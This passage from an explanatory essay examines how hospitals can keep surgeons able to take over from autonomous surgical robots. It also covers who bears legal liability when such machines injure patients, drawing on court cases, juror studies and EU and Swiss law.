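A remote surgeon can do almost as well as one in the room, but only while the robot and the connection work. If either fails, the remote surgeon cannot reach the patient, so a hospital that used the remote supervisors Devgan described to Krader would still need somebody on site who could make the patient safe.

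A patient losing two litres of blood a minute would lose 1.5 litres in 45 seconds, so even the surgeon in the room would be too late. Bainbridge argues that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable. By the same reasoning, a robot that cuts near a large artery should be able to press on it or clamp it without waiting for a surgeon.

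For slower failures, Bainbridge suggests that people can gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. In an operating theatre, an assistant could press on the torn artery. If that reduced the bleeding to a tenth, a surgeon would have up to thirty minutes instead of three, which is enough time to arrive from another room and think.

### One surgeon, several rooms

Two simultaneous bleeds would be rare. More often, a surgeon would take over in one room and stop supervising the others. In the earlier invented example, the surgeon overrode the machine about 36 times in 1,000 operations. If every override led to a full takeover, the surgeon would take over at least once in about 10% of sessions with three simultaneous operations. Each time, the other two machines would have to pause or carry on unsupervised.

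A hospital could limit how many machines one surgeon watches at once, depending on what the machines are doing. A surgeon might watch three machines that can pause safely at any moment, but only one that is working near a large artery. Hospitals could also stagger operations so that no two reach a dangerous step at the same time. These limits would reduce the amount of surgeons' time that the machines save.

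### What practice on patients costs

Surgeons can keep their skills most directly by continuing to do some operations by hand. At the invented complication rates of 3% with the surgeon and 1% with the machine, a surgeon who does 50 manual cases a year would have, on average, one extra serious complication a year.

Practice that harms some patients could still be worthwhile if it made the surgeon much better at rescuing others. Suppose the surgeon notices 60% of the machine's failures in time, and practice lets the surgeon rescue all of those patients instead of half. If the machine fails in 1% of operations, practice saves three patients per 1,000 supervised operations. The surgeon would have to supervise about 330 operations a year for practice to save as many patients as it harms.

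If the machine fails in only 0.1% of operations, there are fewer patients to rescue, and the manual cases do more harm by comparison. The surgeon would then have to supervise about 4,800 operations a year, which is impossible. Practice would also make unnecessary takeovers safer. If the surgeon took over unnecessarily in 3% of safe operations, and practice cut the rate of serious harm in those cases from 8% to 3%, the two figures would fall to about 220 and 800. Bainbridge remarks that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. In surgery, practising on patients would also be hardest to justify with those systems.

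Hospitals can keep surgeons in practice with fewer extra complications by choosing the right cases. In the invented figures, patients with scar tissue have serious complications 6% of the time with a surgeon and 9% with the machine. A hospital with 1,000 patients a year would have 100 such patients, enough to give two surgeons 50 cases each. Assigning these patients to surgeons rather than the machine would prevent three serious complications a year. Patients who refuse the machine would also give surgeons practice, without the hospital adding to their risk for the sake of training.

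Scarred patients are a poor choice for beginners, though, and learning to operate takes more cases than staying in practice: 300 to 450 operations, by the earlier estimate for robotic gallbladder removal. If a trainee did 300 manual operations on typical patients, with a teacher keeping the complication rate at 3%, those patients would suffer six more serious complications than if the machine had operated. With two consoles, a teacher can stay in practice while teaching, according to *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, so each operation could benefit both surgeons. Teaching also takes time, and *Robotic versus Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* notes that hospitals have to balance teaching against use of the operating theatre.

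Doing a minimum number of cases does not guarantee that a surgeon is still competent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends that hospitals audit results with and without AI separately. This is sensible, but 50 manual cases a year are too few to identify most surgeons who have become worse. A surgeon whose complication rate had risen to 8% would have a 23% chance of causing two or fewer serious complications in 50 operations, which would look normal.

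### Simulators, rotas and rescue teams

Manual cases also give surgeons little practice with rare emergencies. If an artery tears in one operation out of 1,000, a surgeon who does 50 manual cases a year will face that emergency about once every 20 years. On a simulator, the same surgeon could practice on ten torn arteries in an afternoon without harming anyone.

Bainbridge thinks trainees can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a simple simulator, but need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. She says training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. A surgical drill could vary the fault and start mid-operation, so that the surgeon has to work out what the machine has already done.

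Simulators could replace much of the emergency training, but whether they can replace operating is less clear. *Robotic versus Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* says that nobody has formally evaluated the existing robotic training courses, which include simulation. In the Italian survey, 41.8% of respondents had no usable simulation software. A hospital could assign some surgeons to simulator practice alone and others to simulator practice plus manual cases, then time how long both groups take to control a bleed in an artificial organ. If the simulator-only group did as well, it would be hard to justify having surgeons operate manually on patients just to practice for emergencies.

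Rotas can help with both skill and attention. A surgeon could alternate between weeks of supervising and weeks of operating by hand, if there were enough suitable manual cases. During a long operation, two surgeons could take turns watching. But if each watched for 30 minutes and arrived 15 minutes early to understand the operation, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, the hospital would pay for one and a half surgeons per machine. Letting a single surgeon perform some of the steps would be cheaper and would also keep that surgeon alert.

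With a separate rescue team, only a few surgeons would need to practice operating manually. If ten surgeons each did 50 manual cases a year on typical patients, the hospital would expect ten extra serious complications a year. With only three rescue surgeons doing the same, it would expect three. But the team would take longer to step in, because it would arrive knowing little about the operation and could be busy with another patient.

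The supervising surgeon would therefore still need only some manual skills. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors can safely practise some tasks less, as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. A supervising surgeon might be able to forget how to sew a perfect join in the bowel, but would still need to know how to stop bleeding and keep the patient stable until the rescue team arrives. The hospital could concentrate its drills on those few skills, which a surgeon can practise on artificial organs or animal tissue.

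### Who may accept the risk of a practice case

When a surgeon operates by hand to stay in practice, the patient takes on a higher risk mainly for the benefit of others. Only the patient, not the hospital or the surgeon, can accept that risk, and only after learning that the machine has better results and that the surgeon wants the practice. A rota that assigned patients to a surgeon on "manual days" without telling them would hide the facts they need to refuse.

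Some patients would probably agree to have a surgeon operate so that the surgeon stays in practice, especially those who prefer a human anyway. The hospital should ask patients at low risk, since an average difference of 2 points in success rates can hide a much larger one for frail patients. It should also make sure that patients can choose the machine without waiting longer or paying more. Otherwise, poorer patients would provide most of the practice.

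If too few patients volunteer and simulators prove an inadequate substitute, the hospital should not count on its surgeons to take over. It could still use the machine for operations that can be paused safely until an experienced surgeon arrives. For operations in which a patient could bleed to death within minutes, it would need a machine that can control the bleeding itself, or a surgeon who still operates regularly.

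## Who is held responsible when a patient is harmed

Suppose an autonomous machine tears an artery while operating on a patient with scar tissue. The supervising surgeon sees the instrument depart from the approved plan, waits 20 seconds and takes over. The surgeon has not stopped a serious bleed by hand for two years and needs five minutes to control this one. The patient survives with permanent kidney damage. The hospital had let the surgeon supervise the machine after two practice operations. The manufacturer had tested it on very few patients with scarring and mentioned this only in the surgeon's manual.

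The patient could sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer, but would have to prove something different against each.

### What the patient has to prove

The claim against the surgeon would be for negligence, so the patient would have to prove that the care was substandard and that it caused the injury. If the patient was losing half a litre of blood a minute, the 20-second wait added only about 170 millilitres to the loss, and the surgeon could argue that the tear would have damaged the kidneys anyway. The slow repair is a stronger complaint. If a well-practised surgeon would have stopped the bleeding in one minute, the patient lost another two litres during the extra four minutes. The patient could also argue that the surgeon should never have used the machine on someone with scar tissue.

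Blaming the machine might not help the surgeon much. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues note that courts have rarely excused doctors for relying on a faulty guideline or diagnostic program. Judges expected the doctors to verify critical information themselves. A supervising surgeon cannot verify every movement of an instrument, so a court would have to decide how much checking is reasonable.

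The hospital may be liable for the surgeon's negligence, as employers normally are for their employees, and it can also be negligent itself. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a hospital could be at fault for using an AI system that is unreliable or not approved for the purpose, for failing to install updates, or for keeping a system whose performance has declined. In the example, the patient would point to the two practice operations and try to show that a stricter requirement would have prevented the injury. Emails from managers urging surgeons to use the machine more often could also help the patient, especially if the hospital had given those surgeons no time to practise operating by hand.

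The manufacturer is liable if the machine was defective, for example because its design was unsafe or its warnings were inadequate. A torn artery does not prove a defect, because even a well-designed machine will injure some patients. The patient might argue that a safer machine would have stopped as soon as its instrument deviated from the approved plan, and the manufacturer would reply that the surgeon could have pressed the stop button.

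A contract can change who pays. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that companies supplying AI systems may ask hospitals to accept disclaimers and indemnity clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. A hospital that agreed to such a clause could have to pay for the supplier's mistake.

American patients might not be able to sue the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state-law claims over the design or warnings of a device with premarket approval, unless the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements. Manufacturers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, such as TSolution One, generally lack this protection. If the FDA required premarket approval for more autonomous machines, the machines would be better tested, but an injured patient might be able to sue only the surgeon and the hospital.

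The patient could also lose all claims against the manufacturer, the surgeon and the hospital. If the machine was well designed, the warnings were clear, and the surgeon and hospital acted reasonably, the injury may be one of the complications that still occur at a complication rate of 1%, for which ordinary liability law provides no compensation.

### The learned intermediary

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients about a drug or device by warning the doctor. The doctor then decides what to tell the patient. The doctrine assumes that the doctor knows both the product and the patient, and independently judges whether the product suits the patient.

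A lawsuit over da Vinci tested how far this protects the maker of a surgical robot. In 2008, Scott Bildsten used da Vinci to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. According to Owens (2017), writing for the Washington Supreme Court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. It recommended patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and it warned that the patient had to lie steeply tilted, head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and three earlier lower abdominal surgeries. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply.

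Bildsten had done two robotic prostate removals under an experienced surgeon's supervision, which was all the hospital required. Taylor's operation was his first unsupervised one. Experts testified that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures. Taylor suffered a torn rectum, became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later.

Taylor's side settled with the surgeon and the hospital before the trial, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that it had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. But Owens held that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, and that the judge should have told the jury so. A manufacturer can rely on the doctor to warn the patient, but it must warn the hospital itself, because the hospital needs the warnings to decide which surgeons may use the robot. Owens compared the hospital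 to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

The court ordered a new trial. It also held that the jury should judge Intuitive's warnings under strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence. The jury could still consider whether Bildsten's own negligence relieved Intuitive of liability.

The state's hospital association had supported Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not best placed to decide which procedure a patient should have. It may also have thought that warnings would put hospitals at a disadvantage, since a hospital that has read them will find it harder to defend letting a surgeon operate alone after two supervised cases.

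Yeary (2017), on a blog about drug and device law, calls the decision "bizarre" and says the duty to warn hospitals had no precedent. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the decision an outlier that courts elsewhere are unlikely to follow. Both take the manufacturers' side, but the decision does rest on a Washington statute, so courts in other states are free to disagree.

In Washington, the manufacturer in the opening example would face liability because it warned only the surgeon. In another state, the learned intermediary doctrine might protect it. That protection would be fair for the warning about scar tissue, since the surgeon could have acted on it before the operation. It would be less fair for a warning that the machine occasionally cuts too deep, because a surgeon cannot judge much in the half-second before a cut. A hospital that used a stroke robot with no specialist in the building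 would have nobody on site to act as the intermediary.

### Lawsuits over AI-guided sinus surgery

The recent lawsuits closest to autonomous surgery concern software that guides surgeons. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described two Texas suits over the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system.

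The surgeon Marc Dean performed sinus operations on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and both had strokes afterward. Ralph alleges that the TruDi system gave Dean misleading information about the position of his instruments. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system unreliable, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both suits were ongoing when it published its report.

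The FDA's records do not settle the question either. In the three years or so before TruDi had AI, the agency received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA does not intend them to establish causes. Judging whether the system became more dangerous would also require knowing how many operations used it in each period.

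Ralph has sued the companies, but a court filing listed by the AI Incident Database describes Dean as a nonparty to her suit. Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Such payments could complicate a learned-intermediary defence, because the doctrine relies on the doctor's independence.

Ralph's lawyers have already asked the court to make Dean provide evidence. *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026), published in the same month as the Reuters report, described a federal judge in Fort Worth urging both sides in a suit over AI-guided surgery, apparently Fernihough's, to resolve a disagreement about evidence themselves. A patient injured by an autonomous machine would depend even more on such evidence, because only the machine's records could show what it detected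 before it cut, and the manufacturer might be the only party able to interpret them.

### Whom the public blames

Juries decide many American malpractice cases, so public opinion about blame matters. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) report the iRobotSurgeon survey, which ran online throughout 2020. They recruited people through social media and through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where respondents earned $1 each. The 2,191 respondents, from 78 countries, each read five scenarios in which a patient was harmed and chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or somebody else was most responsible.

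| Scenario | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operates remotely through a robot, and a major blood vessel is cut | Surgeon | 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope malfunctions and misinforms the surgeon about a blood vessel | Manufacturer | 69.6% |
| A robot misplaces a spinal screw that the surgeon had programmed correctly | Manufacturer | 63.4% |
| A robot plans and performs a hip replacement under supervision; the operation succeeds technically, but the pain gets worse | Surgeon | 45.6% |
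| A robot makes every decision in a cancer operation and cannot manage a complication | Manufacturer | 36.7% |

In the cancer scenario, 33.4% held the surgeon most responsible and 23.3% the hospital. Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that the surgeon takes blame even without any role in the decisions. They connect this to the moral crumple zone, Madeleine Elish's term for a human who takes the blame when a system he or she barely controlled fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

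The survey supports this idea less clearly than the conclusion suggests. The hip surgeon had recommended an operation that went to plan but did not help. Many respondents may have blamed the surgeon for the recommendation, which the surgeon did control. Only about 14% blamed the manufacturer, which is reasonable if the robot worked as intended. The cancer surgeon had referred the patient for the robot's operation, so even that surgeon had some involvement.

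The spinal screw scenario is a better test of the moral crumple zone, because the robot clearly made the mistake while a surgeon supervised. Most respondents blamed the manufacturer, but in the scenario an investigation had already cleared the surgeon of programming the robot wrongly. Real patients and juries often don't know at first what went wrong, and surgeons may then be the easiest people to blame. Surgeons therefore have good reason to insist that the machine record its plan, its movements and every override.

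The respondents were also disproportionately male, medically trained and highly educated. Healthcare workers tended to blame surgeons more and manufacturers less than other respondents did. Twenty-seven of the 78 countries had only one respondent each. Respondents could not divide the blame, although juries often can.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments with mock jurors come closer to a trial, though most concern doctors who read scans or prescribe drugs. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, the experiment mentioned earlier, Tobia and colleagues (2021) gave each participant one of four stories about an AI that recommended a drug dose. The recommended dose was standard or unusual, the doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient always came to harm. Participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted a standard dose the AI recommended,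 but doctors who rejected an unusual dose and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

That second result conflicts with Price and colleagues' analysis, which holds that a doctor who provides standard care is safe from liability. A jury may therefore hold a surgeon liable for operating by hand against a machine's advice, even while operating by hand is still accepted practice and the legal rule would protect the surgeon.

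In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues presented 1,334 adults with hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a finding on a scan. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had caught the finding than if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

The team then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% found that the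 radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice.

If the two groups were equal in size, the true difference probably lies between 11 and 33 percentage points. The radiologist reached the same wrong answer in both versions, so the participants were responding to how carefully the radiologist worked. Slightly more than half still found against the radiologist who looked twice.

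Surgeons could copy part of this procedure by planning the operation before seeing the machine's plan, comparing the two, and recording any reason for disagreeing. But nobody can perform the same cut twice, and a surgeon may have only seconds to respond once the machine is moving.

The experiments also leave out the most important surgical case, in which the machine makes a mistake, such as tearing an artery, after the surgeon fails to override it. Jurors might then blame the manufacturer. In the scenarios behind the 75% and 53%, the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. Jurors may also judge a surgeon who wrongly takes over from a machine more harshly than a radiologist who leaves an existing disease untreated, because the surgeon injures a patient who might have been fine. The participants read a short story and answered alone, without hearing experts from both sides or arguing with one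 another as real jurors do.

### When overriding and not overriding are both risky

The table applies these results to a supervising surgeon. The last column is a prediction, since none of the experiments involved an autonomous surgical machine.

| The machine | The surgeon | How the patient comes to harm | The likely accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds an alarm | Takes over | The takeover goes badly | Poor surgical skill |
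| Sounds an alarm | Lets it continue | The alarm was right | Ignoring a warning |
| Sounds no alarm | Takes over | The machine would have finished safely | Overruling a better operator |
| Sounds no alarm | Lets it continue | The machine makes a mistake | Failing to supervise |

If jurors treat surgeons as they treat radiologists, the legally safest course for a surgeon is to agree with the machine. A surgeon would then take over at every alarm and otherwise leave the machine alone. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists already have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

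Taking over from the machine at every alarm might improve a surgeon's legal position while making patients' results worse. The hypothetical alarm described earlier sounds in 90% of operations that are about to go wrong and 5% of safe ones. If the machine fails in 0.1% of operations, taking over at every alarm would prevent 0.9 serious harms per 1,000 patients. It would also lead to about 50 unnecessary takeovers, which would cause 1.5 serious harms if 3% of them went badly.

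Statistics about errors would probably encourage surgeons to leave a good machine alone, because in court they would favour the surgeon who did nothing. A surgeon who ignored a true alarm could tell the jury that 98% of the alarms were false. But if a surgeon took over without an alarm and injured the patient, the patient's lawyer could tell the jury that the machine completes 999 operations out of 1,000 safely.

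As the machine improves, a larger share of injured patients will be people the surgeon injured by overriding it. The numbers are serious harms per 1,000 patients for the moderate surgeon in the earlier example, who catches 60% of failures and interrupts 3% of safe operations.

| Machine's failure rate | Harms the surgeon fails to prevent | Harms the surgeon causes by overriding | Harms the surgeon prevents |
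|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With the least reliable machine, about four in five injured patients could complain that the surgeon failed to step in, while with the most reliable one, more than two-thirds could complain that the surgeon stepped in wrongly. The middle row is the most troubling because the surgeon's overrides still prevent more harm than they cause, yet they account for over half of the injured patients. The patients whom the surgeon saved have no reason to sue and may not know they were in danger. A hospital that judged its surgeons by their lawsuits could therefore discourage overrides that were helping patients.

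Jurors' attitudes could also affect when a surgeon takes over. With the earlier numbers, taking over is best for the patient when the chance of serious harm exceeds about 2.9%. If jurors were twice as likely to blame a surgeon for taking over and causing harm as for failing to take over, a surgeon who wanted to avoid blame would wait until the chance reached about 5.7%. If they were twice as likely to blame the surgeon for failing to take over, the surgeon would do so at about 1.5%. Patients do best if the law treats the two mistakes equally and asks whether the decision was reasonable given what the surgeon could see at the time.

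### Rules that would change the surgeon's incentives

Several proposed and enacted rules would divide responsibility differently.

| Rule | Status | Likely effect on the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Certification for each AI tool | SAGES white paper's proposal | A reason to learn how the machine fails |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Enacted in 2024 | Less likely to be the patient's main target |
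| Shared liability | Already possible in many courts | A smaller bill, but still a reason to supervise carefully |
| No-fault compensation | Exists for medical injuries in some countries | Less fear of lawsuits over either kind of mistake |
| Legal trust in certified robots | One scholar's proposal for Switzerland | Freedom to rely on the machine until something looks wrong |

Hashimoto and colleagues want hospitals and surgical societies to certify surgeons for each AI tool. Training would cover the tool's known failures, the patients it suits and when to override it. If an uncertified surgeon used the tool without telling the patient, an injured patient could sue for lack of informed consent, even if the surgeon had operated competently. Hashimoto and colleagues also want developers to build in limits that stop surgeons from using a tool on patients it doesn't suit, which could have prevented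 the injury to the patient with scar tissue.

A certificate would give surgeons a clear way to show they were competent to supervise. But Hashimoto and colleagues argue that experience with an AI system depends less on repeated practice than on knowing its limits. That may be true of software that gives advice. A surgeon who supervises an autonomous machine also has to be able to stop a bleed. The certificate should therefore include a practical test of taking over from the machine.

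The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to claim against the manufacturer. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A patient with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the product was defective once the patient shows that this is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own software updates introduce.

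EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Claims over older machines still fall under the 1985 rules. If a hospital owns two similar machines, a patient injured by the newer one could therefore have a much easier claim.

Under the directive, a surgeon's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective machine owes the patient. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the surgeon afterwards, so the surgeon still has a reason to supervise carefully, and the manufacturer has a reason to record every moment when a surgeon could have intervened. If the machine was not defective, the directive does not help the patient, who would have to prove that the surgeon or hospital was negligent.

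Shared liability lets a court divide responsibility. Suppose it awards the patient in the opening example $1 million and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the manufacturer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the surgeon. If each pays only its own share, the surgeon owes $200,000, but the patient loses half the award if the manufacturer is bankrupt. If the patient can collect the full award from any of the three, the hospital and surgeon have to cover the bankrupt manufacturer's share, which would give them a reason to avoid machines from financially weak companies. Dividing responsibility also reduces the pressure to find one culprit, but the patient still has to prove a case against each defendant.

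A no-fault scheme, such as New Zealand's for injuries from medical treatment, pays injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was to blame. In the opening example, the patient would have to show that the treatment caused the kidney damage, but not that anyone had been negligent. Surgeons could decide whether to override the machine with less concern about how a jury would judge them. They would also have less financial reason to stay alert, so hospitals and professional regulators would need to investigate careless supervision separately.

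A no-fault scheme could also increase the pressure to hand over control. Suppose the fund pays $200,000 for each serious complication and charges hospitals according to their results. A hospital would contribute $2,000 for each operation by a machine with a 1% complication rate and $6,000 for each operation by a surgeon with a 3% rate. It would pay the extra $4,000 even for operations that surgeons do to stay in practice. A flat charge would avoid this, but it would give manufacturers and hospitals less reason to prevent injuries.

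In Switzerland, a careless surgeon can face criminal charges as well as a civil claim. De Snaijer's *Trusting Robots* discusses whether the surgeon may trust a robot as a colleague. Under the principle of trust, which Swiss courts first developed for road traffic, members of a surgical team may assume that the others are doing their jobs carefully unless something suggests otherwise, so the surgeon does not have to check everything the anaesthetist does. So far, the principle covers only humans, partly because a robot cannot be criminally responsible. If it also covered robots, there might be nobody to hold responsible when a patient is harmed.

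De Snaijer argues that surgeons should be able to trust a robot once a competent authority has certified it as safe, and should distrust it until then. Surgeons would still have to supervise the robot and respond to signs of trouble, but not check every small movement. She suggests the CE mark, which devices need for sale in the European Union and Switzerland, could serve as the certificate. She says that under present law, surgeons risk prosecution if they use a robot that injures someone, and could also be liable if they operate by hand when a robot would have been safer.

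The first of those risks may be smaller than it sounds because, by De Snaijer's own account, surgeons are not negligent if even a careful surgeon could not have regained control in time. The CE mark is also a weak basis for trusting the machine in a particular operation, since it shows only that a device meets European requirements, not that it works well in patients with scar tissue. A certificate listing the operations and patients for which the machine had good results would be more useful.

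Swiss law already treats it as negligent to take on a task one cannot handle properly. De Snaijer applies this to surgeons who cannot take over when a robot fails. The surgeon in the opening example could therefore be at fault for agreeing to supervise. Her proposal would not remove that duty, so surgeons who trusted their machines would still need to keep up their manual skills. She does not discuss surgeons whose hospitals tell them to use a robot, but a surgeon who had asked for time to practise and been refused would have a good argument that the hospital should share the blame.
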